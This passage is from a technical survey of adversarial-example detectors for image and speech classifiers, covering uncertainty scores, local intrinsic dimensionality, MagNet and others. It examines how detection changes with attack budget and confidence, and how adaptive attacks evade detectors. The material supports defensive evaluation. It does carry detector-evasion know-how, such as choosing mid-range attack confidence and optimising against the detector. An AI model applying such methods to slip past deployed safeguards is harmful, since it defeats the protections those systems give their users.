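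The dropout network's overconfidence is compatible with the AUC of about 0.85 that dropout uncertainty achieved against FGSM on MNIST, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every clean digit had an entropy of 0.001 and every attacked digit had an entropy of 0.05, the AUC would be 1, even though the network would still be very confident about the attacked digits.

FGSM is also the attack least likely to reveal a fall in uncertainty. The formulas allow an iterated attack to build up evidence for the wrong class, and 990 units of it would lower u to 0.01. The FGSM curves therefore don't show that evidential classification prevents such a fall.

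*Deep Evidential Regression*, by Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), applies the idea to networks that predict a quantity instead of a class. Their main test estimates the distance to each point in a photograph of an indoor scene. The network outputs four numbers for each pixel: the predicted distance γ and three others, ν, α and β, that describe how well the evidence supports it. Its epistemic uncertainty is

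β / (ν(α − 1))

Error and uncertainty both rose steadily as ε increased in an FGSM attack. The uncertainty was concentrated in the parts of the image where the errors were largest.

A regression curve can keep rising where a classification curve would turn down. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so pushing one class far enough ahead removes the uncertainty. A predicted distance can be wrong by any amount without its estimated variance having to shrink. But this doesn't guarantee a rise under stronger attacks, and Amini and colleagues say they don't propose the method as a defence against the best attacks of the time.

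### Speech recognition

The entropy of a classifier's output can still help detect adversarial examples made by an iterated attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) attacked systems that transcribe spoken digits, using PGD to make each system output a digit sequence of the attacker's choice. They tested a standard network, an ensemble of five networks, a dropout network with 100 passes, and a Bayesian network, which samples its weights from a learned distribution. The table gives AUCs for 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked recordings.

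| Network | Entropy, ε = 0.02 | Entropy, ε = 0.05 | Mutual information, ε = 0.02 | Mutual information, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.997 | 0.989 | not defined | not defined |
| Ensemble | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.964 | 0.993 |
| Dropout | 0.991 | 0.978 | 0.411 | 0.498 |
| Bayesian | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.462 | 0.794 |

Entropy did slightly worse at the larger budget for every network, but the drop was far smaller than on MNIST. One likely reason is that Däubener and colleagues scored each recording by its highest entropy at any time step. The network outputs a separate set of class probabilities at each short step, so an attacker has to make it confident at every step to lower the score, whereas an attack on an image has only one prediction to make confident. The detector also fits a normal distribution to clean scores and flags any recording whose score is improbable under that distribution,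 so it can catch unusually low entropy as well as high.

The two budgets cover much of the range in which the attack was improving. The attack's success at producing the chosen digits rose until ε was about 0.04 and then levelled off, but the uncertainty results don't extend beyond ε = 0.05. The recogniser was also very small, with two hidden layers of 100 units and a vocabulary of ten digits.

On speech, mutual information was no better than chance for the dropout network at either budget, while entropy was nearly perfect. On the cats and dogs images, mutual information did better than entropy, so a defender who chose an uncertainty score from the image results would have chosen badly for speech. Even within speech, a dropout score that worked at one budget could fail at the next. Dropout variance had an AUC of 0.94 at ε = 0.02 but only 0.64 at ε = 0.05.

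## Why do distance-based scores fail to rise against high-confidence attacks?

A distance-based score rises when an input lies far from the clean data. An attack with a high κ (the lead that the wrong class must have over the right one) can push an image's hidden-layer features deep into the wrong class. If those features end up surrounded by the features of genuine members of that class, the score tends to stay low. The clearest measurements are of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a detection score.

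### Local intrinsic dimensionality

LID estimates how many dimensions the clean data fill around a given point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many points. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball takes in 1,024 times as many, so most of a point's neighbours lie near the outer edge of the ball, at almost the same distance. The estimator works backwards from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest clean examples:

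LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/r_k) )⁻¹

Suppose a clean image has five neighbours at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Their natural logarithms are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51, −0.22 and 0, which average −0.65, so the LID is 1/0.65, or about 1.5. If an attacked image has neighbours at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the logarithms average −0.108 and the LID is about 9.2.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends only on the ratios between an image's distances to its nearest neighbors, so multiplying all the distances by ten would not change it. An image can therefore lie far from all the clean data and still have a low LID.

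Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to score high because they assumed that clean images of one class lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An attacker can change every pixel, so the altered image almost certainly leaves that surface, though it stays close to it. Its nearest neighbours then probably come from more than one manifold, and together they fill more dimensions than a clean image's neighbours do. They add that if nearly all the neighbours came from the original manifold, the image would probably not be adversarial. They don't discuss an image whose neighbours nearly all come from the manifold of the wrong class.

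Their detector computes LID at every layer of the classifier, using 20 or 30 neighbours from a random batch of 100 clean images. A logistic regression then combines the values into one probability. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the detector had an AUC of 0.99 on MNIST, 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on SVHN. Kernel density, a score based on how crowded the clean data are around the input, had AUCs of 0.95, 0.91 and 0.87 on the same three datasets, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the LID of attacked images stood out most in the final layer, which holds the class probabilities. Ma and colleagues left the effect of attack confidence to future work.

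### A plateau at 43%

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) studied that question in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. They used Ma and colleagues' networks and default settings, and ran oblivious Carlini-Wagner attacks at five values of κ. In one set of tests they trained a separate detector on attacks at each κ, and in another they trained a single detector on attacks at all five. The table gives detection rates, with the AUC in brackets.

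| κ | CIFAR-10, trained at the same κ | CIFAR-10, trained at all five | MNIST, trained at the same κ | MNIST, trained at all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.17% (0.99) | 44.58% (0.84) | 58.56% (0.89) | 44.75% (0.83) |
| 10 | 65.35% (0.94) | 43.05% (0.83) | 53.83% (0.86) | 44.75% (0.82) |
| 20 | 43.18% (0.83) | 42.67% (0.82) | 36.79% (0.79) | 31.14% (0.76) |
| 30 | 43.31% (0.83) | 43.69% (0.82) | 31.45% (0.78) | 31.85% (0.75) |
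| 40 | 40.38% (0.83) | 41.65% (0.82) | 48.89% (0.82) | 39.21% (0.78) |

Training the detector at the attack's κ favours the defender, who would not normally know the attacker's settings. Still, on CIFAR-10 the detection rate halved between κ = 0 and κ = 20 and then stayed level. The curve was flatter for the detector trained on all five strengths, whose detection rate varied by less than three percentage points over the whole range, a difference that could be chance. On MNIST both kinds of detector did worst around κ = 20 to 30 and partly recovered at 40.

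*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that LID misses high-confidence attacks even when the attacker ignores the detector.

Training on more attacks made detection at κ = 0 much worse, a result that Lu and colleagues call surprising but do not explain. One possible reason is that the logistic regression has a single fixed weight for each layer. At κ = 0 the wrong class is barely more probable than the right one, which is unlike the output for most clean images, so a large weight on the last layer helps detection. At κ = 10 the wrong class is at least 22,000 times as probable as the right one, and the output may look like an ordinary confident prediction. A detector that has to fit both cases with one set of weights may give less weight to the layer that worked best at κ = 0.

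### What the AUC hides

An AUC of 0.83 sounds respectable next to a detection rate of 43%, but it also counts thresholds that no defender would use.

Lu and colleagues don't state the false positive rate or the threshold behind their detection rates. A threshold of 0.5 is usual for logistic regression, but Ma and colleagues report only AUCs for oblivious attacks, so their paper doesn't confirm it. If clean and attacked scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 and a detection rate of 43% imply a false positive rate of about 6%. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector would catch 38% of attacks, and at 2% only 24%. To catch 90%, it would have to reject nearly half of all clean images.

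The unknown threshold doesn't explain the decline on CIFAR-10. Under the same assumption, if both detectors trained at a single κ had a false positive rate of 5%, they would catch about 95% of attacks at κ = 0 and 38% at κ = 40.

### Attacks made on another network

Lu and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes the images on one network and uses them against another. These attacks often fail at low κ because the two networks have slightly different class boundaries. Raising κ gives the wrong class a larger lead on the first network, which makes the second network more likely to misclassify the image too. Transfer success therefore rises with κ, as attack success rises with ε in other attacks.

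Each detector was trained on attacks of the same type and κ, generated directly against the target network. The undetected success rates in the table are derived from the paper's other figures.

| κ | MNIST: attack success | MNIST: detection rate | MNIST: undetected success | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: detection rate | CIFAR-10: undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 25.9% | 0.6% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
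| 10 | 9.6% | 39.4% | 5.7% | 5.5% | 9.7% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 42.0% | 34.7% | 28.5% | 9.1% | 16.1% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% | 38.1% | 50.8% | 11.9% | 17.5% | 6.6% |
| 40 | 94.8% | 36.3% | 61.4% | 15.6% | 17.7% | 9.6% |

On MNIST, the detection rate hardly changed after κ = 10, while attack success rose from 10% to 95%. An attacker there has no reason to keep κ low, as on the plateau in the earlier model. On CIFAR-10, detection rose too slowly to offset the increase in attack success, and undetected success rates were low mostly because the attack transferred poorly.

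An attack called EAD transferred better. It is a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also penalises the ℓ1 size of the perturbation, the sum of the absolute changes to all values. At κ = 40, the EAD variant that selects its result by the combined ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalty succeeded undetected on 68% of MNIST images and 19% of CIFAR-10 images.

### Surrounded by the wrong class

The plateau probably occurs because a classifier's later layers bring images of the same class together. An adversarial image that only just crosses the boundary lies between two classes and has neighbours from both, but one classified as a bird with high confidence has features like those of real birds, so its neighbours are mostly birds. These neighbours come from a single manifold, so the image's LID is about the same as that of a clean picture of a bird.

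Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, describe the same drift for another family of distance-based detectors. These store reference points zᵢ for each class and compute the support for that class from the input's hidden-layer features z:

Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖²/γᵢ) + b

The exponential shrinks towards zero as z moves away from a reference point. If no class has enough support, the system rejects the input. Crecchi and colleagues chose a threshold that rejects 10% of clean inputs. FADER makes such detectors faster. On MNIST, it cut one detector's reference points from 736 to 10 with no loss of accuracy.

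Crecchi and colleagues tested four detectors with ℓ2 budgets (ε) of up to 5 on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10. Their attack looks for the most confident wrong answer within the budget, so a larger ε also takes the image deeper into the wrong class. At small ε, performance improved as ε grew. They attribute this to slightly altered images leaving their own class and landing far from the other data, where the detector rejects them. As ε grew further, the images moved into another class and the detectors could no longer distinguish them from its members. Crecchi and colleagues plot the rejection rates but don't give the ε at which the detectors stop helping.

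Part of the early improvement may come from how accuracy is calculated. Rejecting an image counts as an error when there is no attack but as correct at any ε above zero. Accuracy could therefore jump by up to 10 percentage points at the smallest perturbation even if no score changed.

On MNIST, when the attacker didn't know about the defence, three of the four detectors improved again at the largest budgets, with rejection rates rising as ε increased. Crecchi and colleagues attribute this to images passing out of the wrong class and back into empty space. The partial recovery of LID at κ = 40, also on MNIST, might have the same cause.

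### How far the evidence goes

Other results fit this explanation less well. Ma and colleagues tested the version of BIM that runs through all its iterations, here 50, which they believe takes images well beyond the class boundary. Like the images in the previous section, these have unusually low uncertainty. If depth in the wrong class were enough to hide an image, LID should have missed them. Instead, LID detected them with an AUC of 0.998 on CIFAR-10, and 0.92 when the detector had trained only on the single-step gradient attack. Kernel density had an AUC of 0.99.

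The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that gives the wrong class the required lead, κ, which may leave the image among ordinary members of that class. BIM keeps raising the loss for as long as it runs, so it may push the image past them, to features more extreme than any real bird produces. If so, raising κ would help the attacker only up to a point.

EAD's detection rate at low confidence is hard to reconcile with this explanation. At κ = 0 its images need only just cross the boundary, yet on CIFAR-10 the LID detector caught only 43% of them, compared with 89% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The rate rose to 60% at κ = 10, then fell to 41% at κ = 40. When Lu and colleagues selected the images by ℓ1 size alone, the rate fell from 65% to 42%, as the explanation predicts. Detection therefore depends on the kind of perturbation as well as the confidence.

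None of these papers reports which classes the neighbours of an attacked image belong to. Counting the neighbours from each class, at each layer and each κ, would test the explanation directly.

There is better evidence that LID rises when an image moves away from all the clean data. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, derive upper and lower bounds on the LID of an altered image. Let d₀ be its distance from the original image, d₁ its larger distance from some other clean image, and F(r) the share of the data within distance r of it. Leaving out a small correction term, both bounds reduce to

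LID ≈ ln(F(d₁)/F(d₀)) / ln(d₁/d₀)

Suppose ten times as many images lie within d₁ as within d₀. If d₁ is five times d₀, the LID is about 1.4. If a larger perturbation makes d₁ only 1.25 times d₀, the LID is about 10.3. But a larger perturbation also changes the share of images within each distance, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that the LID rises.

Weerasinghe and colleagues measured how local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) changes with perturbation size by moving 50 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the direction that raised the classifier's loss. LID rose as the perturbations grew. They measured distances between the images themselves, not between hidden-layer features, and only 5.6% of the perturbations on MNIST and 0.65% on CIFAR-10 moved an image towards the clean reference image. The perturbations were also very large, up to 2.5 times the distance between the original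 and the reference image, and the researchers' bounds became unstable for very small perturbations.

### Reconstruction error rises late

MagNet, which rejects images that its autoencoder can't rebuild well, does catch high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attacks. A higher confidence parameter κ usually requires a larger change to the pixels. MagNet measures reconstruction error in pixels, so the larger change raises its score even when the classifier's confidence is high.

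*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines this detector with a "reformer", an autoencoder that processes each accepted image before classification. The reformer can undo small perturbations that the detector misses. Meng and Chen set every threshold on clean images, allowing false positive rates of 0.1% for each detector on MNIST and between 0.5% and 1% on CIFAR-10. They then ran oblivious Carlini-Wagner attacks with κ from 0 to 40 on MNIST and 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10, and counted an attacked image as handled if the detector rejected it or the classifier classified it correctly.

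On MNIST the system handled more than 99% of attacked images at every κ. On CIFAR-10 it handled more than 80%, with a dip in the middle of the range. At low κ the reformer usually restored the right answer, and at high κ the detector usually rejected the image. In between, the reformer began to fail before the detector became effective. Meng and Chen call this range a window of opportunity for the attacker.

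For CIFAR-10, MagNet adds detectors that compare the classifier's output on an image with its output on the reconstruction. When the classifier is very confident, the two outputs can look identical, so these detectors divide the logits by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and the wrong one's logit leads by 100 in the attacked image and by 60 in the reconstruction. With T = 1, the wrong class's probability rounds to 100% for both images. With T = 10 the probabilities are still close, at 99.995% and 99.75%, but with T = 40 they are 92% and 82%. A lower temperature works better if a weaker attack gives the wrong class a lead of 10 and reconstruction turns it into a deficit of 10. The wrong class's probability then falls from 73% to 27% at T = 10, but only from 56% to 44% at T = 40. In MagNet's tests, low temperatures also worked better at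 low attack confidence (κ) and high temperatures at high κ, and the defense used both T = 10 and T = 40.

Later tests found a much deeper dip. The table gives undetected success rates, calculated from results in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* by Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018). An image counts as a success only if it passed the detector and was still misclassified after the reformer processed it.

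| κ | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 21.9% | 19.9% | 29.3% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 88.3% | 49.7% | 73.6% |
| 20 | 8.6% | 87.9% | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 30 | 3.8% | 77.5% | 37.1% | 61.6% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 66.9% | 27.7% | 54.7% |
| 60 | not tested | not tested | 10.4% | 28.3% |
| 80 | not tested | not tested | 2.7% | 9.6% |

Detection does eventually rise with κ. On CIFAR-10, attacks work best at κ = 10 to 20, and a defender who tested only at κ = 80 would see almost every attack fail. The strict thresholds probably delay the rise, since allowing a higher false positive rate would let the detectors catch more attacks at middle values of κ.

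The 52% on CIFAR-10 conflicts with Meng and Chen's result, which implies less than 20% at every κ. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team could not reproduce the original performance even with the published training settings, so they trained their own MagNet. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was also weaker than Meng and Chen's, with 86.9% accuracy on clean images compared with 90.6%. Hsu and colleagues report the same clean accuracies, but the two teams share three members, so their results are not independent.

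MagNet did far worse against EAD than against the Carlini-Wagner attack. On MNIST at κ = 15, EAD's undetected success rate was 90%, compared with 10% for Carlini-Wagner. After each step, EAD resets any pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value and shrinks every larger change by β. With β = 0.1, a change of 0.08 disappears and a change of 0.30 becomes 0.20. The attack therefore concentrates its changes on the pixels that affect the classifier most.

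Lu and colleagues tried to strengthen MagNet. On MNIST, adding the two output-comparing detectors cut EAD's best success rate from 90% to 56%. Giving the autoencoders 256 filters per layer instead of 3 improved the defence against the Carlini-Wagner attack but raised EAD's best rate to 94%. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised EAD's best rate from 80% to 94%. A more capable autoencoder may reproduce EAD's few large changes along with the rest of the picture, which would lower the attacked image's reconstruction error.

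## What happens to the curve when the attacker knows the detector?

An attacker who knows the detector can search for a perturbation that fools the classifier and also has a low detector score. Under the best possible search, the score curve for a single image can only stay level or fall as the perturbation budget ε grows.

### Why a larger budget never hurts the attacker

Let x be an image of class y, f the classifier, s the detector score and d the distance in the chosen norm. The lowest score that a misclassified version of x can have within the budget is

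m(ε) = min{ s(x′) : d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y }

If the budget increases from ε to ε′, every candidate x′ for the minimum remains a candidate, because any point within ε of x is also within ε′. Adding candidates can't raise a minimum, so m(ε′) ≤ m(ε). The proof requires no assumptions about s or f, so it holds for trained detectors, uncertainty scores and distance-based scores.

If no version within ε fools the classifier, we can set m(ε) to infinity. The curve then starts at infinity, drops to a finite value at the smallest ε where some version fools the classifier, and never rises after that. In the frog example, the picture made at 16/255 scored 0.93, but m(16/255) is at most 0.12 because the misclassified picture made at 4/255 scored 0.12.

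Across a whole test set, the best attack's undetected success rate is the share of images with m(ε) ≤ τ, which can't fall as ε grows. In the earlier model, undetected success against the steadily rising score dropped from 39% at ε = 2 to under 0.1% at ε = 8. But an attacker with a budget of 8 can choose a perturbation of size 2, so the defender should expect at least 39% undetected success at both budgets.

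Once ε exceeds the distance from x to a genuine image of another class, the attacker can submit that image, which gets a score typical of clean images. The usual definition of an adversarial example excludes this case.

The argument is reversed for attack confidence, κ. A higher κ removes candidates, so the lowest possible score can rise. This doesn't protect the defender, because the attacker chooses κ. Against MagNet on CIFAR-10, for instance, an informed attacker would use κ = 20 rather than 80.

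### Why measured curves rise anyway

Most of the rising curves in earlier sections come from oblivious attacks, which do nothing to keep the detector score low. Some attacks, such as FGSM, also always use their whole perturbation budget, so when the budget grows they can no longer use the smaller perturbations it still allows.

If an attack targets the detector and may use less than its full budget, a rising curve for a single image means the optimiser failed to find the minimum. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for attacks on classifiers, where an attack is probably flawed if its success rate ever falls as the budget grows. They also advise testers to confirm that an iterated attack beats a single-step one, and to plot success against the number of iterations. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) automates such debugging with metrics that each detect one type of optimisation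 failure.

A tester can remove the rise by running the attack at several budgets and keeping, for each image, the lowest-scoring misclassified version found so far. The resulting curve can't rise, but it may still lie above the true minimum.

The average score of successful attacks can rise with the perturbation budget even when the optimiser works perfectly. Suppose a test has two images. The first can fool the classifier from 2/255 upward, with a lowest score of 0.1, and the second only from 8/255 upward, with a lowest score of 0.7. The average over the images that fool the classifier rises from 0.1 at 2/255 to 0.4 at 8/255, although neither image's score has risen. With τ = 0.5, the detection rate among successful attacks rises from 0% to 50%. The undetected success rate, which always counts both images, is 50% at both budgets.

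This effect may be common, because the images that are hardest to misclassify need the largest perturbations, and these often have higher scores. Dividing by the total number of images avoids it.

### An attack on the classifier and the detector together

Metzen and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, which they call a dynamic adversary, against their CIFAR-10 detector. In each iteration, the attack changes every pixel value by

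0.25 · [ (1 − σ) · sign(g_classifier) + σ · sign(g_detector) ]

Here g_classifier is the gradient that raises the classifier's loss, and g_detector is the gradient that raises the detector's confidence that the image is clean. The value moves by a quarter of a pixel step where the two gradients have the same sign. If their signs differ, it moves by 0.25 · (1 − 2σ) in the classifier's direction, which is 0.1 steps at σ = 0.3 and 0.05 at σ = 0.4. The classifier's gradient therefore always sets the direction when σ is below 0.5, and the detector's gradient only shrinks the changes that would lower the detector's confidence.

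The budget was ε = 1 on the 0–255 scale, so no pixel value could change by more than one step. Metzen and colleagues tried eleven values of the weight σ from 0 to 1. At σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, the detector's accuracy was close to chance, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 91.3% to below 30%. A detector at chance level rejects attacked images no more often than clean ones. If it rejected 5% of each, the attack would have succeeded undetected on at least 64% of the images the classifier originally got right.

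Metzen and colleagues then trained a new detector against the adaptive attack. During training, they altered each image with probability one half, using a random σ and the current detector, so the attacks changed as the detector learned. They saw a risk that this process would not converge, but in practice training was stable. The new detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ. If clean and attacked images count equally, 70% could mean a detection rate of 45% with 5% false positives, which would still miss more than half of the successful attacks.

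Metzen and colleagues left out attacks that didn't change the classifier's prediction, so the results for different weights cover different sets of images. The results also cover only one perturbation budget, so they don't show how the retrained detector's score changes with ε.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that the improvement may occur because fewer perturbations fool both networks after retraining, or because such perturbations still exist but lie in irregular regions that gradient-based attacks have trouble finding. In the second case, m(ε) is still low and a better optimiser could find it.

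Later attacks gave reason to doubt detectors in general. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten published detection methods. In 2019, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran presented an attack that nearly always evades Roth and colleagues' noise test.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr proves that a detector robust at ε would also give us a classifier robust at ε/2. We can therefore judge a detector's claims without designing a new attack, by comparing them with the best known results for classification.

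Let F be the classifier and detector combined, which returns either a class or ⊥, meaning rejection. Its robust risk with detection is

R(ε) = E[ max over d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{ F(x) ≠ y or F(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

The indicator 1{·} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so R(ε) is the share of images on which the system fails Tramèr's stricter standard from the first section. The condition on clean images prevents a system from reaching zero risk by rejecting everything.

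Tramèr builds a new classifier, G, that handles a possibly altered image x̂ as follows:

1. Run F on x̂. If F returns a class, return that class.
2. If F rejects x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that F accepts, and return its class.
3. If F rejects every image in that range, return a random class.

Suppose F is robust on x at ε, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If F accepts x̂, its answer is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If F rejects x̂, any image the search finds lies within ε/2 of x̂ and hence within ε of x, so F's answer for that image is also right. The search always has at least one image to find, because F accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of x̂. G therefore classifies x correctly under any perturbation of at most ε/2.

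For example, suppose F is robust on the frog at 8/255 and rejects a version altered by 4/255. G searches all pictures within 4/255 of that version, which include the original photograph. All of them lie within 8/255 of the original, where F never accepts "bird". Tramèr compares this to the coding theory result that a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

G would be very slow to run. Its second step searches a 3,072-dimensional region for a point that a neural network accepts, and no known method is guaranteed to find one in reasonable time. An ordinary gradient search might miss every accepted image, and the proof would then fail.

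But G needs no more training data than F, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images. Nobody has shown how more computation at test time would bring accuracy on new attacked images up to that level. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90% for a classifier without detection at 4/255, where the best known result was about 79%. This argument rests on current knowledge, and Tramèr accepts that inefficient methods might turn out to help.

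The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. If this detector accepted a wrong answer at x̂, the classifier would have to give that answer everywhere within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is right, so the detector can't accept the wrong answer. However, the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

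Rejection helps less if the defender isn't allowed to reject harmless perturbations. Suppose the step loss of Chen and colleagues penalises rejection for perturbations up to αε. For two classes and the best width of rejection zone, they show that the system's error is at most the original classifier's robust error at

(1 + α)ε/2

At α = 0, the classifier must be robust at ε/2, as in Tramèr's result. The required radius rises to ¾ε at α = 0.5 and to the full ε at α = 1, where the bound no longer shows any benefit from rejection.

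### What published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the reduction to 14 published detectors. For each one, he estimated the implied robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the miss rate and the classifier's error on clean images from 100%. This may count some failures twice, so the implied accuracy could be higher than his estimate. Papers that reported only an AUC didn't give enough information for this calculation. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than the best known one.

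The table gives six examples, including the LID detector of Ma and colleagues, the *Feature Squeezing* detector, and detectors by Raghuram, Miller, Jha and their colleagues.

| Detector | Dataset and norm | ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, ℓ2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram | MNIST, ℓ2 | 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
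| *Feature Squeezing* | ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

Raghuram and colleagues used an adaptive attack, but their MNIST budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore replace most images with a real image of a different digit, which no detector can distinguish from clean data. The reported attack did far worse than this trivial substitution, so its optimiser must have been far from the minimum.

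Only the claims for Roth's and Jha's detectors fall below the results of the best known classifiers. The 66% for Roth and colleagues probably comes from their tests against an informed attacker. Their standard oblivious test implies 88%, which would also have exceeded the best classifiers' 79%.

Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. His audit therefore shows that the reported detection rates are unlikely to hold against every attack within the same perturbation budget, not that they were wrong for the attacks tested.

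Certified defences come with a mathematical proof of their robustness, so it can't be overstated in this way, and their results fit the reduction closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, use the reduction to build a defence. Their defender sees the whole batch of unlabelled, possibly attacked test images before choosing a classifier. If the classes are 2ε from the boundary, in theory a defender who can also reject inputs can withstand perturbations of up to 3ε, compared with ε without rejection. However, the theoretical algorithm may fail to find a suitable classifier. A practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection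 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against attacks that included one designed specifically to defeat it.

### Attacks on uncertainty scores

An attacker can target an uncertainty score directly. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) measures the uncertainty span, the range between the lowest and highest entropy that an attacker can reach within ε. The attack lowers entropy by strengthening the predicted class and raises it by pushing the class probabilities towards equality. By the same argument as for m(ε), the true span cannot shrink as ε grows.

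They argue that adversarial training narrows the span without any special defence. The network becomes harder to push to a class boundary, where entropy is highest, and it also becomes less confident on clean images, so an attacker has to lower the entropy further. For two classes, if the true probability of one class is z and the attacker can shift the network's output by β, the best output for the network is

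z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the network should output 0.77 instead of 0.95, which raises its entropy from 0.20 to 0.54. The derivation assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between network and attacker, and Ledda and colleagues present it as a guide rather than a full theory.

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained networks, using 8,000 images per dataset and 150 PGD iterations. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14 of the 15 networks had average spans between 0.34 and 0.92, where the maximum possible entropy is 2.30. The remaining network had a span of 0.15, but they call this result unreliable because the network's design hinders gradient attacks. On ImageNet at 4/255, the spans ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, where the maximum possible entropy is 6.91.

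Entropy can have a narrow span and still be a poor detector score. One network had the second narrowest span on CIFAR-10 partly because its entropy was high on almost everything, including clean images. The attack on ordinary images also leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could cause a wrong answer and hide it.

A test on unfamiliar images comes closer, because any class the network assigns them is wrong. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from outside its classes, and lowered the entropy of those 800. The table gives the AUC of entropy for six networks.

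| Unfamiliar images | Networks | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes from CIFAR-100 | five | 0.82–0.84 | 0.74–0.77 | 0.64–0.68 |
| New classes from CIFAR-100 | the sixth | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| MNIST digits | five | 0.60–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 | 0.54–0.75 |
| MNIST digits | the sixth | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The AUC fell with ε for every network and both kinds of image, as we'd expect when the attack targets the score. For the sixth network, attacked images from new classes usually had lower entropy than ordinary images. Its accuracy under standard attacks was only slightly below that of the other five, so robust accuracy was of little use in predicting this.

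Ledda and colleagues still count these results as a success for adversarial training. In their earlier work on undefended networks, even a small perturbation could push the entropy of unfamiliar images below that of every familiar one. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) also reports that the entropy of unfamiliar images fell as perturbations grew, and nearly matched that of familiar images at ε = 0.5. But *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes an adversarially trained network that did well under standard attacks and poorly under attacks on its entropy.

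Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found that better robust accuracy doesn't reliably produce a better uncertainty score. They compared six existing adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at 8/255 and rejecting images with high entropy. Their main measure reflects how often a system accepts a wrong answer, averaged over all rejection rates, so lower is better. Replacing basic adversarial training with a newer method, IKL-AT, raised average accuracy on clean and attacked images from 68.05% to 69.90%, but the error measure got slightly worse, from 7.85 to 8.00. In one set of tests under attack, three strong methods could accept only 18% to 26% of images while keeping errors at 5%.

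Sournac and colleagues also propose a training method that keeps a network's evidence for each class similar on clean and attacked images. It raised average accuracy to 71.84% and lowered the error measure to 6.52. The method trains on attacks that distort the evidence, but ordinary attacks on the class worked about as well. The main tests used attacks on the class too, so an attacker who also lowered the entropy might get more wrong answers accepted.

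## Can a detector be built whose score rises early enough?

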